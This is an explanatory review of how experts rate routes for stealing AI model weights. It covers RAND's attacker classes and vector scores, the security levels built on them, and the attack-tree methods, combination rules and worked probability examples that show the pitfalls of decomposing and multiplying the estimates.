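# Attack-Tree Decomposition and Holistic Judgment in Rating Weight-Theft Routes

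## What is being rated, and how has it been rated so far?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. AI developers, and the governments and researchers who monitor them, therefore want to know how hard a given set of weights would be to steal. Known thefts are too few to extrapolate from, so the answers come mostly from experts, who rate how feasible a theft would be for each kind of attacker. Security standards for AI developers are based partly on these ratings.

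An expert can rate a route or an attack in two ways. Holistic judgment means giving it one overall rating without having to break it down. Decomposition means estimating the parts of the question separately and combining the estimates by a stated rule. Which method gives better ratings is disputed, and the evidence comes from judgment experiments, security exercises and risk assessment in other fields.

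The main published ratings for weight theft come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organization RAND. RAND concentrated on weights because they are the product of costly computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The developer can also no longer restrict or monitor how the model is used. RAND counted at least one case, and perhaps two, in which a leading model of its day had already leaked irretrievably.

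Weights are also easier to guard than the other ingredients because they take up terabytes and few people need to read the whole file. An engineer, by contrast, can memorize an architecture and take it elsewhere.

### Routes, vectors and stages

A weight-theft route is a complete sequence of steps that gives an attacker a usable copy of the weights. A stage is a step that the route requires. A typical route has four stages: initial access to the company's systems, privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions than the initial access gave), reaching where the weights are stored, and exfiltration (getting the copy out).

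An attack vector is one method of attack, such as social engineering, in which the attacker tricks a person into helping. A vector like this may provide only initial access. Several vectors can serve the same stage of a route, and one vector can appear at different stages of different routes. A few are nearly complete routes in themselves, such as model extraction, in which the attacker infers weights from a large number of the model's answers. For most vectors, though, a high rating means that one step of a route is easy and doesn't show how hard the other steps are.

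An invented example shows the two ways of rating. A panel wants to know how likely a criminal group is to steal a model from a particular company by a particular four-stage route. Asked for a holistic judgment, an expert thinks the matter over and answers 20 percent. Asked for a decomposition, the same expert gives the group a 60 percent chance of initial access, then a 50 percent chance of escalating privileges once inside, a 40 percent chance of reaching the weights after that, and a 50 percent chance of getting them out. The last three are conditional estimates: each assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. Multiplied together, the four numbers give

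0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6 percent.

The same person's first answer to the question is now more than three times their second, and the arithmetic cannot show which is closer to the truth. Multiplying the stage estimates is also only one way to combine them. A panel might instead base the rating on the hardest stage, or draw an attack tree, a diagram that uses AND and OR nodes to connect the ways of reaching a goal and so can represent many routes at once.

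To choose between such answers, researchers need a measure of how good a probability is. One measure is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an expert gives each of a hundred operations a 20 percent chance of success and about twenty succeed, the expert is well calibrated at that level. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster can pass it by giving every case the average success rate, without telling easy targets from hard ones.

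The Brier score also rewards distinguishing thefts that succeed from those that fail. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. In the example, if the theft fails, the 6 percent forecast scores 0.0036 and the 20 percent forecast scores 0.04. If it succeeds, they score 0.88 and 0.64. Over many similar routes, the 6 percent forecast would have the better average score if fewer than 13 percent of the thefts succeeded, and the 20 percent forecast would if more than 13 percent did.

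Weight theft has produced few outcomes to score ratings against, and attackers and victims hide many of them. National security experts told RAND that victims and governments had never publicly revealed the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks the experts knew of. Researchers therefore have to test rating methods on outcomes from other subjects.

### How RAND collected its scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six were other senior staff there. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at such organizations, and two specialized in insider threats. With their help, RAND drew up the two sides of a grid, with attackers along one and methods of attack along the other.

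RAND defined five classes of operational capacity for attackers, OC1 to OC5. The classes describe operations, so the same state agency can mount an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. Each class includes all the capacities of those below it. RAND set the upper bounds roughly as follows.

| Class | Who carries it out | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
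| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; insiders have access instead |
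| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from running unauthorized code to supply chain attacks and human intelligence (such as bribery and extortion). It included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it in the real world. Without such evidence, a vector could still qualify if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified to real uses that had never become public.

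The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). In later rounds RAND showed them the tentative scores and asked for corrections, and at the end it held in-person workshops where they could argue with one another. The grid has 190 cells, and a full breakdown by stage would need far more estimates. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND encouraged them to begin with the scores they thought were wrong, which was a sensible use of their time but makes it hard to tell whether the experts agreed with an undisputed score or never considered it.

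The published figure in each cell is a rough, rounded summary of expert opinion. RAND calls it a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a mathematical average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of single numbers. RAND also set aside opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something its members had done several times. Readers cannot recompute a score from the individual answers, and the table gives one whole number per cell with no indication of how much the experts' opinions varied.

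| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days (flaws the vendor does not know of) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks (those with no outside connection) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
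| Side-channel attacks (reading leaked signals such as radio emissions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RAND described the experts' disagreements in words instead of reporting a spread of scores. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They differed little over ordinary digital attacks and a great deal over physical intrusion, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual ways into data or networks. Their answers varied particularly widely on side-channel attacks and large stocks of zero-days. On vectors specific to AI, most agreed that the answers were unknown. The scores are thus firmest for weak attackers using familiar methods. For the most capable states, whose methods are largely secret, a single score represents a wide range of opinion.

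### What a score means

Each of RAND's scores from 1 to 5 stands for a range of probabilities, whereas ratings on such scales often convey only an order. According to a note under the table, 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. In principle, then, someone with enough outcomes could check the scores for calibration. What counts as a success depends on definitions that RAND also gave to the experts.

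The score measures how likely a single operation of the given class is to succeed with the vector under real conditions. Several attempts together have a better chance than one. A 10 percent chance earns the lowest score, but ten independent attempts with that chance would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time.

The experts were to assume that the target was an average technology company with only the security that is available everywhere. But if a vector was meant to defeat a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they were to assume the target had that defense. A frontier developer that has invested heavily in security is a harder target than the one they rated.

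An attack succeeds if it directly advances the theft, even if more steps are needed to obtain the weights. RAND gives the example of a software flaw that lets an attacker run code on a company device. Exploiting the flaw counts as a success if running code there brings the attacker closer to the weights, and as a failure if the device is a random one with no useful permissions.

The likelihood is the chance that three conditions all hold: the target has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and the risk. Being able to exploit the weakness includes being able to carry out any other attacks that must come first.

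So the experts rated links holistically. They gave each vector one number that covered the existence of the weakness, the attacker's skill, the groundwork and the attacker's motives, and they did not rate any complete route. Turning the scores for a route's vectors into probabilities and multiplying them would count the prerequisites twice under RAND's definition.

Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting into a network and, once inside, a 70 percent chance of gaining wider permissions. The chance of doing both is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. An expert who follows RAND's instructions and treats entry as the prerequisite for the second vector will already include the chance of entry in that vector's rating, giving it 35 percent, or a score of 2. Multiplying that by the 50 percent for entry gives 17.5 percent, which is half the correct figure and low enough for a score of 1. Multiplying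 the ratings also counts the attacker's willingness more than once. If there is an 80 percent chance that the attacker will go through with the theft at all, multiplying four link ratings includes that 80 percent four times, reducing it to 41 percent.

The error makes routes look harder than they are, and it grows with the number of links. Assuming an average company makes each link look easier than it would be at a well-defended developer, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

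The definition is also unclear about which attacker is being scored. According to RAND's explanation, each score represents the actor in the class who is best at the attack in question, but the note under the table refers to "a single arbitrary actor". The two readings differ most for OC3, which groups criminal syndicates with disgruntled employees because defending against either takes a comparable investment. On the first reading, the OC3 score for one vector may describe an insider and the score for the next a gang of ten professionals. Combining those scores in one attack chain would assume an attacker who is the insider at one step and the gang at another.

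RAND did not present the table as a rating of routes. It said that assessing vectors in isolation leaves out other parts of an operation, including "the ability to creatively string these attack vectors together". It expected its recommendations to reflect that ability indirectly, through the experts' general advice. It also warned that the assessments may be too low, because capable states probably have methods that nobody else has discovered, and because an agency that has already built its tools spends much less on its next attack than the full cost of developing one.

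### From scores to security levels

RAND used the scores to decide which security measures belong in the benchmark for each of its five proposed security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the class of operation that a system at that level can withstand. An SL3 system, for example, can likely thwart OC3 operations, but an SL5 system need only "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. To place a measure, RAND looked up the vector it defends against and found the weakest class of attacker with a feasibility score above 1 for that vector. The measure enters at the level corresponding to that class.

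The rule therefore adds defenses against individual zero-days at SL2, where the score first reaches 2, and defenses against side-channel attacks at SL4. Across the whole table, it adds countermeasures to ten vectors at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one, military takeover, at SL5.

Since a score of 1 covers chances of up to 20 percent, "feasible" here means that a single operation has a better than one-in-five chance of success. An attack that would work one time in six counts as infeasible. How far a score is above 1 makes no difference to the rule, so a vector that first becomes feasible with a 4 enters at the same level as one that does so with a 2. The experts often put vectors close to the 20 percent threshold. In 28 of the 38 rows, the first score above 1 is exactly 2. If the center of mass in that cell had been one point lower, the countermeasures would have moved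 up at least one level or, in the case of military takeover, dropped out. Six of the 28 are at SL4 and SL5, which rest on the scores for OC4 and OC5, where the experts agreed least.

Besides applying the rule, RAND considered how measures interact and the need for several layers of defense in case one fails. It also revised the benchmarks over repeated consultations, a process it describes as general engagement with feedback rather than a strict formula. RAND therefore used holistic judgment twice, first to score the vectors and then to assemble the levels. The second round could correct for what the first had missed about whole routes, but readers can't tell how much it did.

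*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety framework whose numbered security levels broadly match RAND's. The developer adopted RAND's goals and principles but not its lists of concrete measures, which is consistent with RAND's warning that the benchmarks are not a complete standard. The developer also used RAND's attacker classes to argue for a modest level of protection. It reasoned that the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to threaten the weights as an OC3 group could.

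Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turned RAND's top security level into draft requirements on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and security specialists. The main adversary they plan for is RAND's OC5 operation, which has 1,000 people and a billion dollars. The draft calls for a network with no outside connections and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that a thief who gets past every other defense still cannot take them. Many of the requirements need years of planning, and Thiergart and colleagues began with those because developers could not add them at short notice. Companies would therefore have to act on a judgment about OC5 attackers long before anyone could test it.

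### The 2026 study of algorithmic insights

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) assessed the theft of the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems, rather than the theft of model weights. It kept the five attacker classes and nine categories of attack from RAND's 2024 study and listed 44 vectors, counting 38 as inherited from that study and six as new. The new ones include elicitation, in which a spy draws secrets out of a researcher in friendly conversation, and shoulder surfing, which is reading someone's screen in passing. The 38 vectors counted as inherited do not exactly match the 38 in the 2024 table. They include seduction and leakage through coding assistants, which were not in that table, and omit password cracking, which was.

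Twenty experts took part in the main exercise, ten in person at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by worksheet. Participants received worksheets two weeks ahead for rating the feasibility of attacks and the effectiveness of defenses. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and asked participants to comment on the draft framework.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give two accounts of the scoring. According to their findings chapter, experts rated each vector for each attacker class from 1 to 5, using the 2024 method adapted for the new asset. In the account in their research approach chapter, experts answered on a binary scale, and the researchers aggregated the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. The researchers then compared perceived defensive strength with perceived attacker capability to obtain "gap scores", which showed where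 a security level looked too weak or too strong.

The two procedures can give very different numbers. Suppose every expert believes an attack has a 30 percent chance of success and would call it feasible. The attack scores 2 on the 2024 scale, but it scores 5 if the five-point score reflects the share of experts who answered yes. The second score measures agreement among experts, so it can be high even for an attack that usually fails. The full results might have shown which procedure the study used, but the appendix it cites for them covers compartmentalization (dividing secrets among separate groups) and contains no scores.

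The experts still rated vectors one at a time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state that these vectors are individual techniques, not complete operations, which will typically chain several together. Neither study asked experts to rate a whole route or to give conditional estimates for its stages.

In 2024 all five human intelligence vectors scored 1 for both OC1 and OC2, but in 2026 the participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs. Much of the change probably comes from the difference in asset. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a brief conversation can convey some insights but not terabytes of weights. Switching from probabilities to counts of yes answers would also raise scores, and the two effects can't be separated without the figures.

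## How do stage estimates become one rating for a route?

Analysts usually combine estimates for the steps of an attack using an attack tree. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier introduced the term in 1999, though engineers already used similar diagrams, called fault trees, to analyze accidental failures. A combination rule turns the numbers for the steps into one number for the goal. Analysts can choose among several rules, and two common ones can rank the same pair of routes in opposite orders.

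### How an attack tree works

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. The goal, opening the safe, is the root at the top of the tree. Below it are four alternatives: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of them is enough, so the goal is an OR node. Further down, learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node, because the owner must say the combination aloud and the attacker must overhear it. The leaves are the steps that the analyst doesn't break down further.

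The analyst gives each leaf a value and then calculates from the bottom up. In the simplest version, the values are "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if any of its children is, and an AND node only if all of them are. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If higher pay raised the price of that bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack would be to hire thugs to threaten the person, which costs $60,000. Schneier also mentioned using the probability of success as a value, but he gave no rule for combining probabilities.

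A weight-theft route is an AND node with four children, one for each stage. Each stage can be an OR node whose children are the attack vectors that could accomplish it. A tree with three ways to gain initial access, two ways to escalate privileges, one way to reach storage and two ways to get the data out has eight leaves but contains 3 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 12 routes.

*Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) formally defines a tree as a description of a set of complete attacks, each a collection of leaves. Two trees that describe the same set are equivalent even if they are drawn differently, so a sound rule should give both the same value. Mauw and Oostdijk show that a rule does this if the order and grouping of the children make no difference and if AND distributes over OR, as multiplication distributes over addition. The rule for the cheapest attack meets these conditions.

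Some plausible rules give different answers for the same attacks, depending on how the analyst draws them. Mauw and Oostdijk's example is the cost of defending against every attack, where the defender must block at least one step of each. Suppose an attacker needs step A and either step B or step C, and that blocking them costs $5 million, $3 million and $4 million respectively. If the analyst groups B and C as alternatives, blocking both costs $7 million, so the rule selects blocking A for $5 million. If the analyst instead lists the two attacks separately, the rule selects the cheaper block for each, B for $3 million and C for $4 million, and the total is $7 million.

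*Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) examines how precisely an analyst has to state a question before answering it with a tree that includes defensive measures as well as attacks. "What are the costs?" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether the costs are the attacker's or the defender's, or whether the analyst wants the minimum, maximum or average. The answer also depends on whether the attacker can reuse tools. "How feasible is this theft?" is vague in the same way. A panel has to say which class of attacker it means, how many attempts the attacker gets, and whether it is rating one route or all of them.

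### The chain rule and a worked example

For a single route, the rule for probabilities is the chain rule:

P(route) = P(access) × P(escalation, given access) × P(storage, given access and escalation) × P(exfiltration, given all three)

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the probability that the whole route succeeds, whether or not the stages influence one another, as long as each probability after the first is conditional on success at every earlier stage. Since failure at any stage ends the route, the panel needs only the four stage probabilities.

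The figures in this example are invented. An expert gives an attacker a 0.8 chance of initial access, then 0.7 for privilege escalation, 0.5 for reaching storage and 0.4 for exfiltration. Multiplying these gives 0.112, or about 11 percent. The table also shows the result if every estimate is 0.1 lower or 0.1 higher.

| Estimates | Initial access | Privilege escalation | Reaching storage | Exfiltration | Whole route |
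|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.1 lower | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 5% |
| Original | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 11% |
| All 0.1 higher | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 22% |

Few experts could justify giving a stage 0.7 rather than 0.8, yet errors of that size make the highest result more than four times the lowest. These are extreme cases, because all four errors are in the same direction. If the errors were independent and each was equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and +0.1, they would partly cancel, and the result would typically be within two or three percentage points of 11 percent. Errors in the same direction are more likely if one person supplies all four numbers and tends to overrate or underrate attackers.

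An error of a given size also matters more at a hard stage than at an easy one. Lowering initial access from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the route's estimate to 9.8 percent, but lowering exfiltration from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces it to 8.4 percent. A panel with limited time should therefore spend more of it on the stages it thinks the attacker is least likely to complete.

The 11 percent describes one attempt at one route. To find the chance that at least one of two independent events happens, Kordy and colleagues use the standard formula for an OR node:

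P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The subtraction is needed because the sum double-counts the cases in which both events happen. With more than two events, it is easier to multiply the chances of failure and subtract the product from 1. Three independent attempts at the example route would all fail with probability 0.888³ = 0.70, so the chance of at least one success is 30 percent.

The probabilities of alternative routes can also be combined. Suppose a second route, independent of the first, has stage probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, which give it a 7.5 percent chance of success. If the attacker tries both routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.112 + 0.075 − 0.0084 = 0.179, or about 18 percent.

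Kordy and colleagues work through a tree that also includes a defense. An attacker can get at a server by obtaining both an internal connection and a colleague's credentials, by stealing the machine, or by attacking from outside, which works only if the firewall fails. Every basic action, including the firewall, has a 0.4 chance of success. The first way then has a chance of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the second 0.4. The third has a chance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, using the firewall's 0.6 chance of failing. The OR formula gives 0.617 for the whole tree, so an attacker who tries all three ways is more likely than not to succeed, even though each way alone has a less than even chance.

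### Alternatives to the product

A panel can also rate a route by its hardest stage or by the total cost of its stages, instead of multiplying. Mauw and Oostdijk include a version of the hardest-stage rule for skill. In their version, an attack requires as much skill as its most demanding step, and an attacker choosing among attacks needs only enough skill for the least demanding attack. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) lists a rule for probabilities that multiplies at AND nodes but takes the most probable child at OR nodes, which suits an attacker who gets only one try.

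The next table applies four rules to the two example routes. The routes' total costs, $700,000 for the first and $900,000 for the second, are also invented.

| Rule | At an AND node | At an OR node | First route | Second route | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | Sum | Cheapest child | $700,000 | $900,000 | $700,000 |
| Hardest stage | Lowest probability | Highest value | 40% | 50% | 50% |
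| Most likely route | Product | Highest value | 11% | 7.5% | 11% |
| At least one success | Product | OR formula | 11% | 7.5% | 18% |

The second route is easier for the attacker under the hardest-stage rule, but the first is easier under the product. The hardest-stage rule counts only the worst obstacle, so it gives 40 percent both to a route with a single 0.4 stage and to a route with four of them, whose true chance of success is under 3 percent. The rule makes sense for a requirement such as skill, because an attacker who can do the hardest step can do the rest. It makes less sense for chances of failure, which accumulate across stages. For probabilities, the hardest stage is best read as an upper limit, because no route can succeed more often than its least likely stage.

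The cost rule helps check whether the other results are realistic. RAND's OC3 category covers operations with budgets of up to $1 million, such as those of a crime syndicate. Completing every stage of both routes would cost $1.6 million, so a syndicate with that budget could afford either route but not both. The 18 percent in the last row is therefore too high for this attacker.

### Why each estimate must be conditional

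People often give unconditional estimates where the chain rule needs conditional ones. The size of the error depends on how much an early success reveals about the later stages.

Suppose that half of the attackers in a class are strong and succeed at each of the four stages with probability 0.9, while the other half are weak and succeed with probability 0.5. The class average at each stage is 0.7. An expert who estimates 0.7 for every stage and multiplies the estimates gets 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. But the strong attackers complete the route 66 percent of the time and the weak ones 6 percent, so the class as a whole succeeds 36 percent of the time, and the expert's result is too low by a third.

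Each stage filters out weaker attackers, so most of those who get past initial access are strong, and the share of strong attackers grows with each later stage.

| Stage | Strong attackers among those who reach it | Chance of success for those who reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 50% | 0.70 |
| Privilege escalation | 64% | 0.76 |
| Reaching storage | 76% | 0.81 |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 0.84 |

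Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives the correct 36 percent. To estimate those numbers, an expert must picture the attackers who would reach each stage, who are better on average than those who began the operation. Differences between targets have the same effect, because an intruder who has passed two stages at a company has probably found a badly defended one. RAND's OC3 class, which combines gangs of professionals with disgruntled employees, is varied enough for differences between attackers to matter if the rating describes an arbitrary member.

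Dependence between stages can also make a route harder than the simple product suggests. If two stages each have an unconditional 50 percent chance of success, multiplying gives 25 percent. But if success at the first stage usually alerts the defenders and leaves the attacker with a 20 percent chance at the second, the true figure is 10 percent.

Over repeated attempts, differences between attackers have the opposite effect and lower the chance of at least one success. If the mixed class above had three independent attempts at 36 percent each, that chance would be 74 percent. But when the same attacker makes all three, the attempts are not independent, because the attacker is equally strong or weak each time. Strong attackers then succeed at least once 96 percent of the time and weak ones 18 percent, which averages to 57 percent. A panel that ignores these differences would underrate a single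 attempt and overrate the benefit of repeated attempts.

In a footnote, Kordy and colleagues limit the bottom-up calculation of probabilities to trees with no dependent actions. An ordinary AND node also doesn't specify the order of its steps, only that they all happen. In *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*, Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015) added a sequential AND node for steps that must happen in a fixed order. In their example, an attacker can take control of a server either by gaining an ordinary user's permissions and then expanding them, or by exploiting two flaws in any order. Only the first way needs the new node. They point out that order matters when an analyst wants to know how long an attack takes or its conditional probability. The stages of a weight-theft route are sequential, since an attacker must reach a file before sending it out.

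Another solution is to convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on the events leading to it. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey by Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, describes Qin and Lee's conversion procedure, which keeps every node of the tree and treats the steps under an AND node as ordered. The network can represent dependence that a plain tree cannot, but someone still has to supply the conditional probabilities.

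### Steps that several routes share

Dependence also arises when the same step appears in more than one branch. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg use the example of an intruder who has to pass a turnstile and then a locked door. To pass the turnstile, the intruder can distract the guard for $30 or forge a badge for $100. To get through the door, the intruder can sneak in behind an employee for $80 or use a forged badge. The bottom-up calculation adds the cheaper option at each barrier, giving $30 + $80 = $110. But one forged badge opens both, so the cheapest attack costs $100. The bottom-up answer is correct only if the intruder needs a new badge for each barrier.

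Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg solve this by carrying more information up the tree. They keep the lowest cost of passing neither the turnstile nor the door, each one alone, and both, instead of just one cost for each. The AND node can then use the $100 cost of passing both. The amount of information doubles with each additional branch the analyst has to track, so the method works best when few branches share steps.

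The same problem affects probabilities. Suppose an attacker has a 0.8 chance of gaining initial access and can then try two independent ways to finish the theft, each with a 0.5 chance of working. At least one works with probability 0.75, so the theft succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. If the analyst instead treats the two ways as separate routes, each has a 0.4 chance, and the OR formula gives 0.64. This is too high because both routes fail if initial access fails, so they are not independent. Multiplying at AND nodes and using the OR formula at OR nodes therefore breaks Mauw and Oostdijk's condition that equivalent trees should have equal values.

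For a pair of unlikely routes, though, the error is limited. The chance that at least one of the 11.2 percent and 7.5 percent routes succeeds must be between 11.2 percent and their sum, 18.7 percent, however the routes depend on each other. Dependence between the stages of one route can cause a much larger error. If the example's four stage estimates were unconditional, the true chance for the whole route could be anything from zero to 40 percent. A panel therefore gains more from careful conditional estimates within each route than from working out exactly how the routes overlap.

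### Why ordinal scores cannot be multiplied

Many rating scales are ordinal, meaning that a higher score indicates a greater likelihood but the distance between scores has no fixed size. Multiplying such scores gives results that depend on how the levels happen to be numbered. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5, one two-stage route has scores of 5 and 1 and another has scores of 2 and 2. The products are 5 and 4, so the first route looks easier. If the same five levels are numbered from 0 to 4, the scores become 4 and 0 for the first route and 1 and 1 for the second. The products are now 0 and 1, so the second route looks easier, even though the underlying judgments are the same.

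RAND's scores stand for probabilities, but the ranges are too wide to multiply usefully. If a route had a conditional estimate of 4, or 60 to 80 percent, at each of its four stages, its overall probability would be between 0.6⁴ and 0.8⁴, or 13 to 41 percent. That could be a 1, 2 or 3 on RAND's own scale. A route with a score of 3 at every stage would have at most a 13 percent chance, so its overall score would always be 1.

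The choice of rule can affect a security verdict, as Lanzinger, Reiche and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification*. They assessed CoRReCt, a system that runs a program on two machines and releases the output only if both results match. They derived the attack tree from a model of the system and an analysis of its code, rather than listing attacks by hand, so the tree includes every successful attack the model allows. They then rated the leaves from 0 to 9 with a questionnaire from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security.

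An attacker could falsify the output by manipulating both machines. Lanzinger and colleagues scored these two steps 5.875 and 3.625 out of 9, and gave the whole attack a likelihood of 2.366, which equals 5.875 × 3.625 ÷ 9. This calculation treats the scores as probabilities of about 65 and 40 percent, but a questionnaire score of 5.875 out of 9 does not mean that the step succeeds 65 percent of the time.

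The resulting likelihood counts as low, which combined with a high impact makes the risk medium. Without CoRReCt, the likelihood is 5.875, or medium, and the risk is high. If Lanzinger and colleagues had used the hardest step instead of multiplying, the likelihood with CoRReCt would have been 3.625. That is lower than 5.875 but still medium in OWASP's bands, so the risk would have remained high. The improvement from high to medium risk therefore depends on the multiplication.

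The hardest-stage rule is safer for ordinal scores because it only compares them. It still requires that a 3 for initial access mean the same as a 3 for exfiltration, and it ignores the number of stages. A panel that wants a probability for the route has to ask for a probability for each stage.

### Where the leaf values come from

The hard part of the method is finding the leaf values, which the formalism does not supply. Schneier wrote that they would presumably come from "painstaking research". Mauw and Oostdijk thought that analysts need creativity only for this step, since the choice of attribute usually determines the rules for calculating the rest. According to *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024), getting accurate values is a main bottleneck, because statistics on attackers' capabilities are scarce and the field changes so fast that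 past data soon go out of date.

*Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2018) argues that small, concrete steps have not proved easier to estimate in practice than a whole attack, although decomposition is attractive partly because they seem to be. Companies often have statistics on broad types of attack, such as the copying of bank cards at cash machines, but none on the particular techniques thieves use. Those statistics belong in the middle of the tree, and the standard bottom-up method does not use data entered there.

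Buldas and colleagues therefore treat the tree as a system of constraints. The combination rules are hard constraints, which every solution must satisfy. Historical frequencies and expert statements, such as "this attack is more common than that one", are soft constraints. A program looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. If the constraints conflict, it either drops some soft ones or changes them as little as possible.

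They tested the method on a tree for cash-machine fraud, using figures for Lisbon that they describe as illustrative. One program found values that fitted the historical data. When they added expert knowledge, the constraints conflicted, because the experts considered two types of fraud equally likely but the historical figures for the two differed. The program resolved the conflict by dropping one historical figure. A second program kept all the constraints but adjusted several of them slightly. All three solutions gave the same probability of fraud at the root but very different values for the nodes below it.

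| Step | Historical data only | Data and expert knowledge, one figure dropped | Data and expert knowledge, several adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud at a machine (root) | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.46% |
| Getting access to the machine | 0.68% | 0.93% | 1.84% |
| Carrying out the fraud after access | 67% | 49% | 25% |
| Stealing the card itself | 50% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

A known total therefore does little to determine the stage estimates. In the weight-theft example, estimates of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 would give the same 11 percent as the original 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, but they would make initial access the strongest barrier and exfiltration the weakest. A developer deciding which defense to improve would draw opposite conclusions from the two sets.

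Consistent values can also be wrong. From 83 frauds at 300 machines over six years, Buldas and colleagues calculate an annual probability of 4.61 percent per machine, but they enter 0.46 percent at the root, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The program still found values that fitted, and the tenfold error went unnoticed. They acknowledge that their method cannot establish whether the data are accurate. Weight-theft estimates are even harder to check, because there are no reliable frequencies for either the stages or whole routes.

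Dang and colleagues carry the uncertainty in the leaf values up the tree by replacing each value with a fuzzy number, a range in which every value has a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. If the four stage estimates in the worked example each had a range of 0.1 on either side, the fuzzy result would run from 5 to 22 percent, with 11 percent the most plausible value. Their algorithm works only on trees in which no two branches share a step.

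Dorfhuber, Eisentraut and colleagues (2024), in *QuADTool*, present software that gives each leaf an estimate, a margin of error and a probability that the true value lies outside the margin. For an AND node with two children, where x₁ and x₂ are the estimates and e₁ and e₂ their margins, the new margin is

x₁e₂ + x₂e₁ + e₁e₂

The chance that every input is within its margin falls with each additional leaf. If two independent inputs are each 95 percent likely to be within their margins, the chance that both are is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent.

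Dorfhuber and colleagues apply this to a tree with five leaves for breaking into a digital power meter. They simulated 1,000 trials for each leaf, which gave margins of about 0.5 to 3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The estimate at the root was 46 percent, with a margin of 12 to 13 points at 77 percent confidence. In a binary tree of about 30 nodes, which is larger than most examples in the literature, 95 percent confidence at each leaf would guarantee only 44 percent at the root. With 99 percent at each leaf, the root would have 85 percent.

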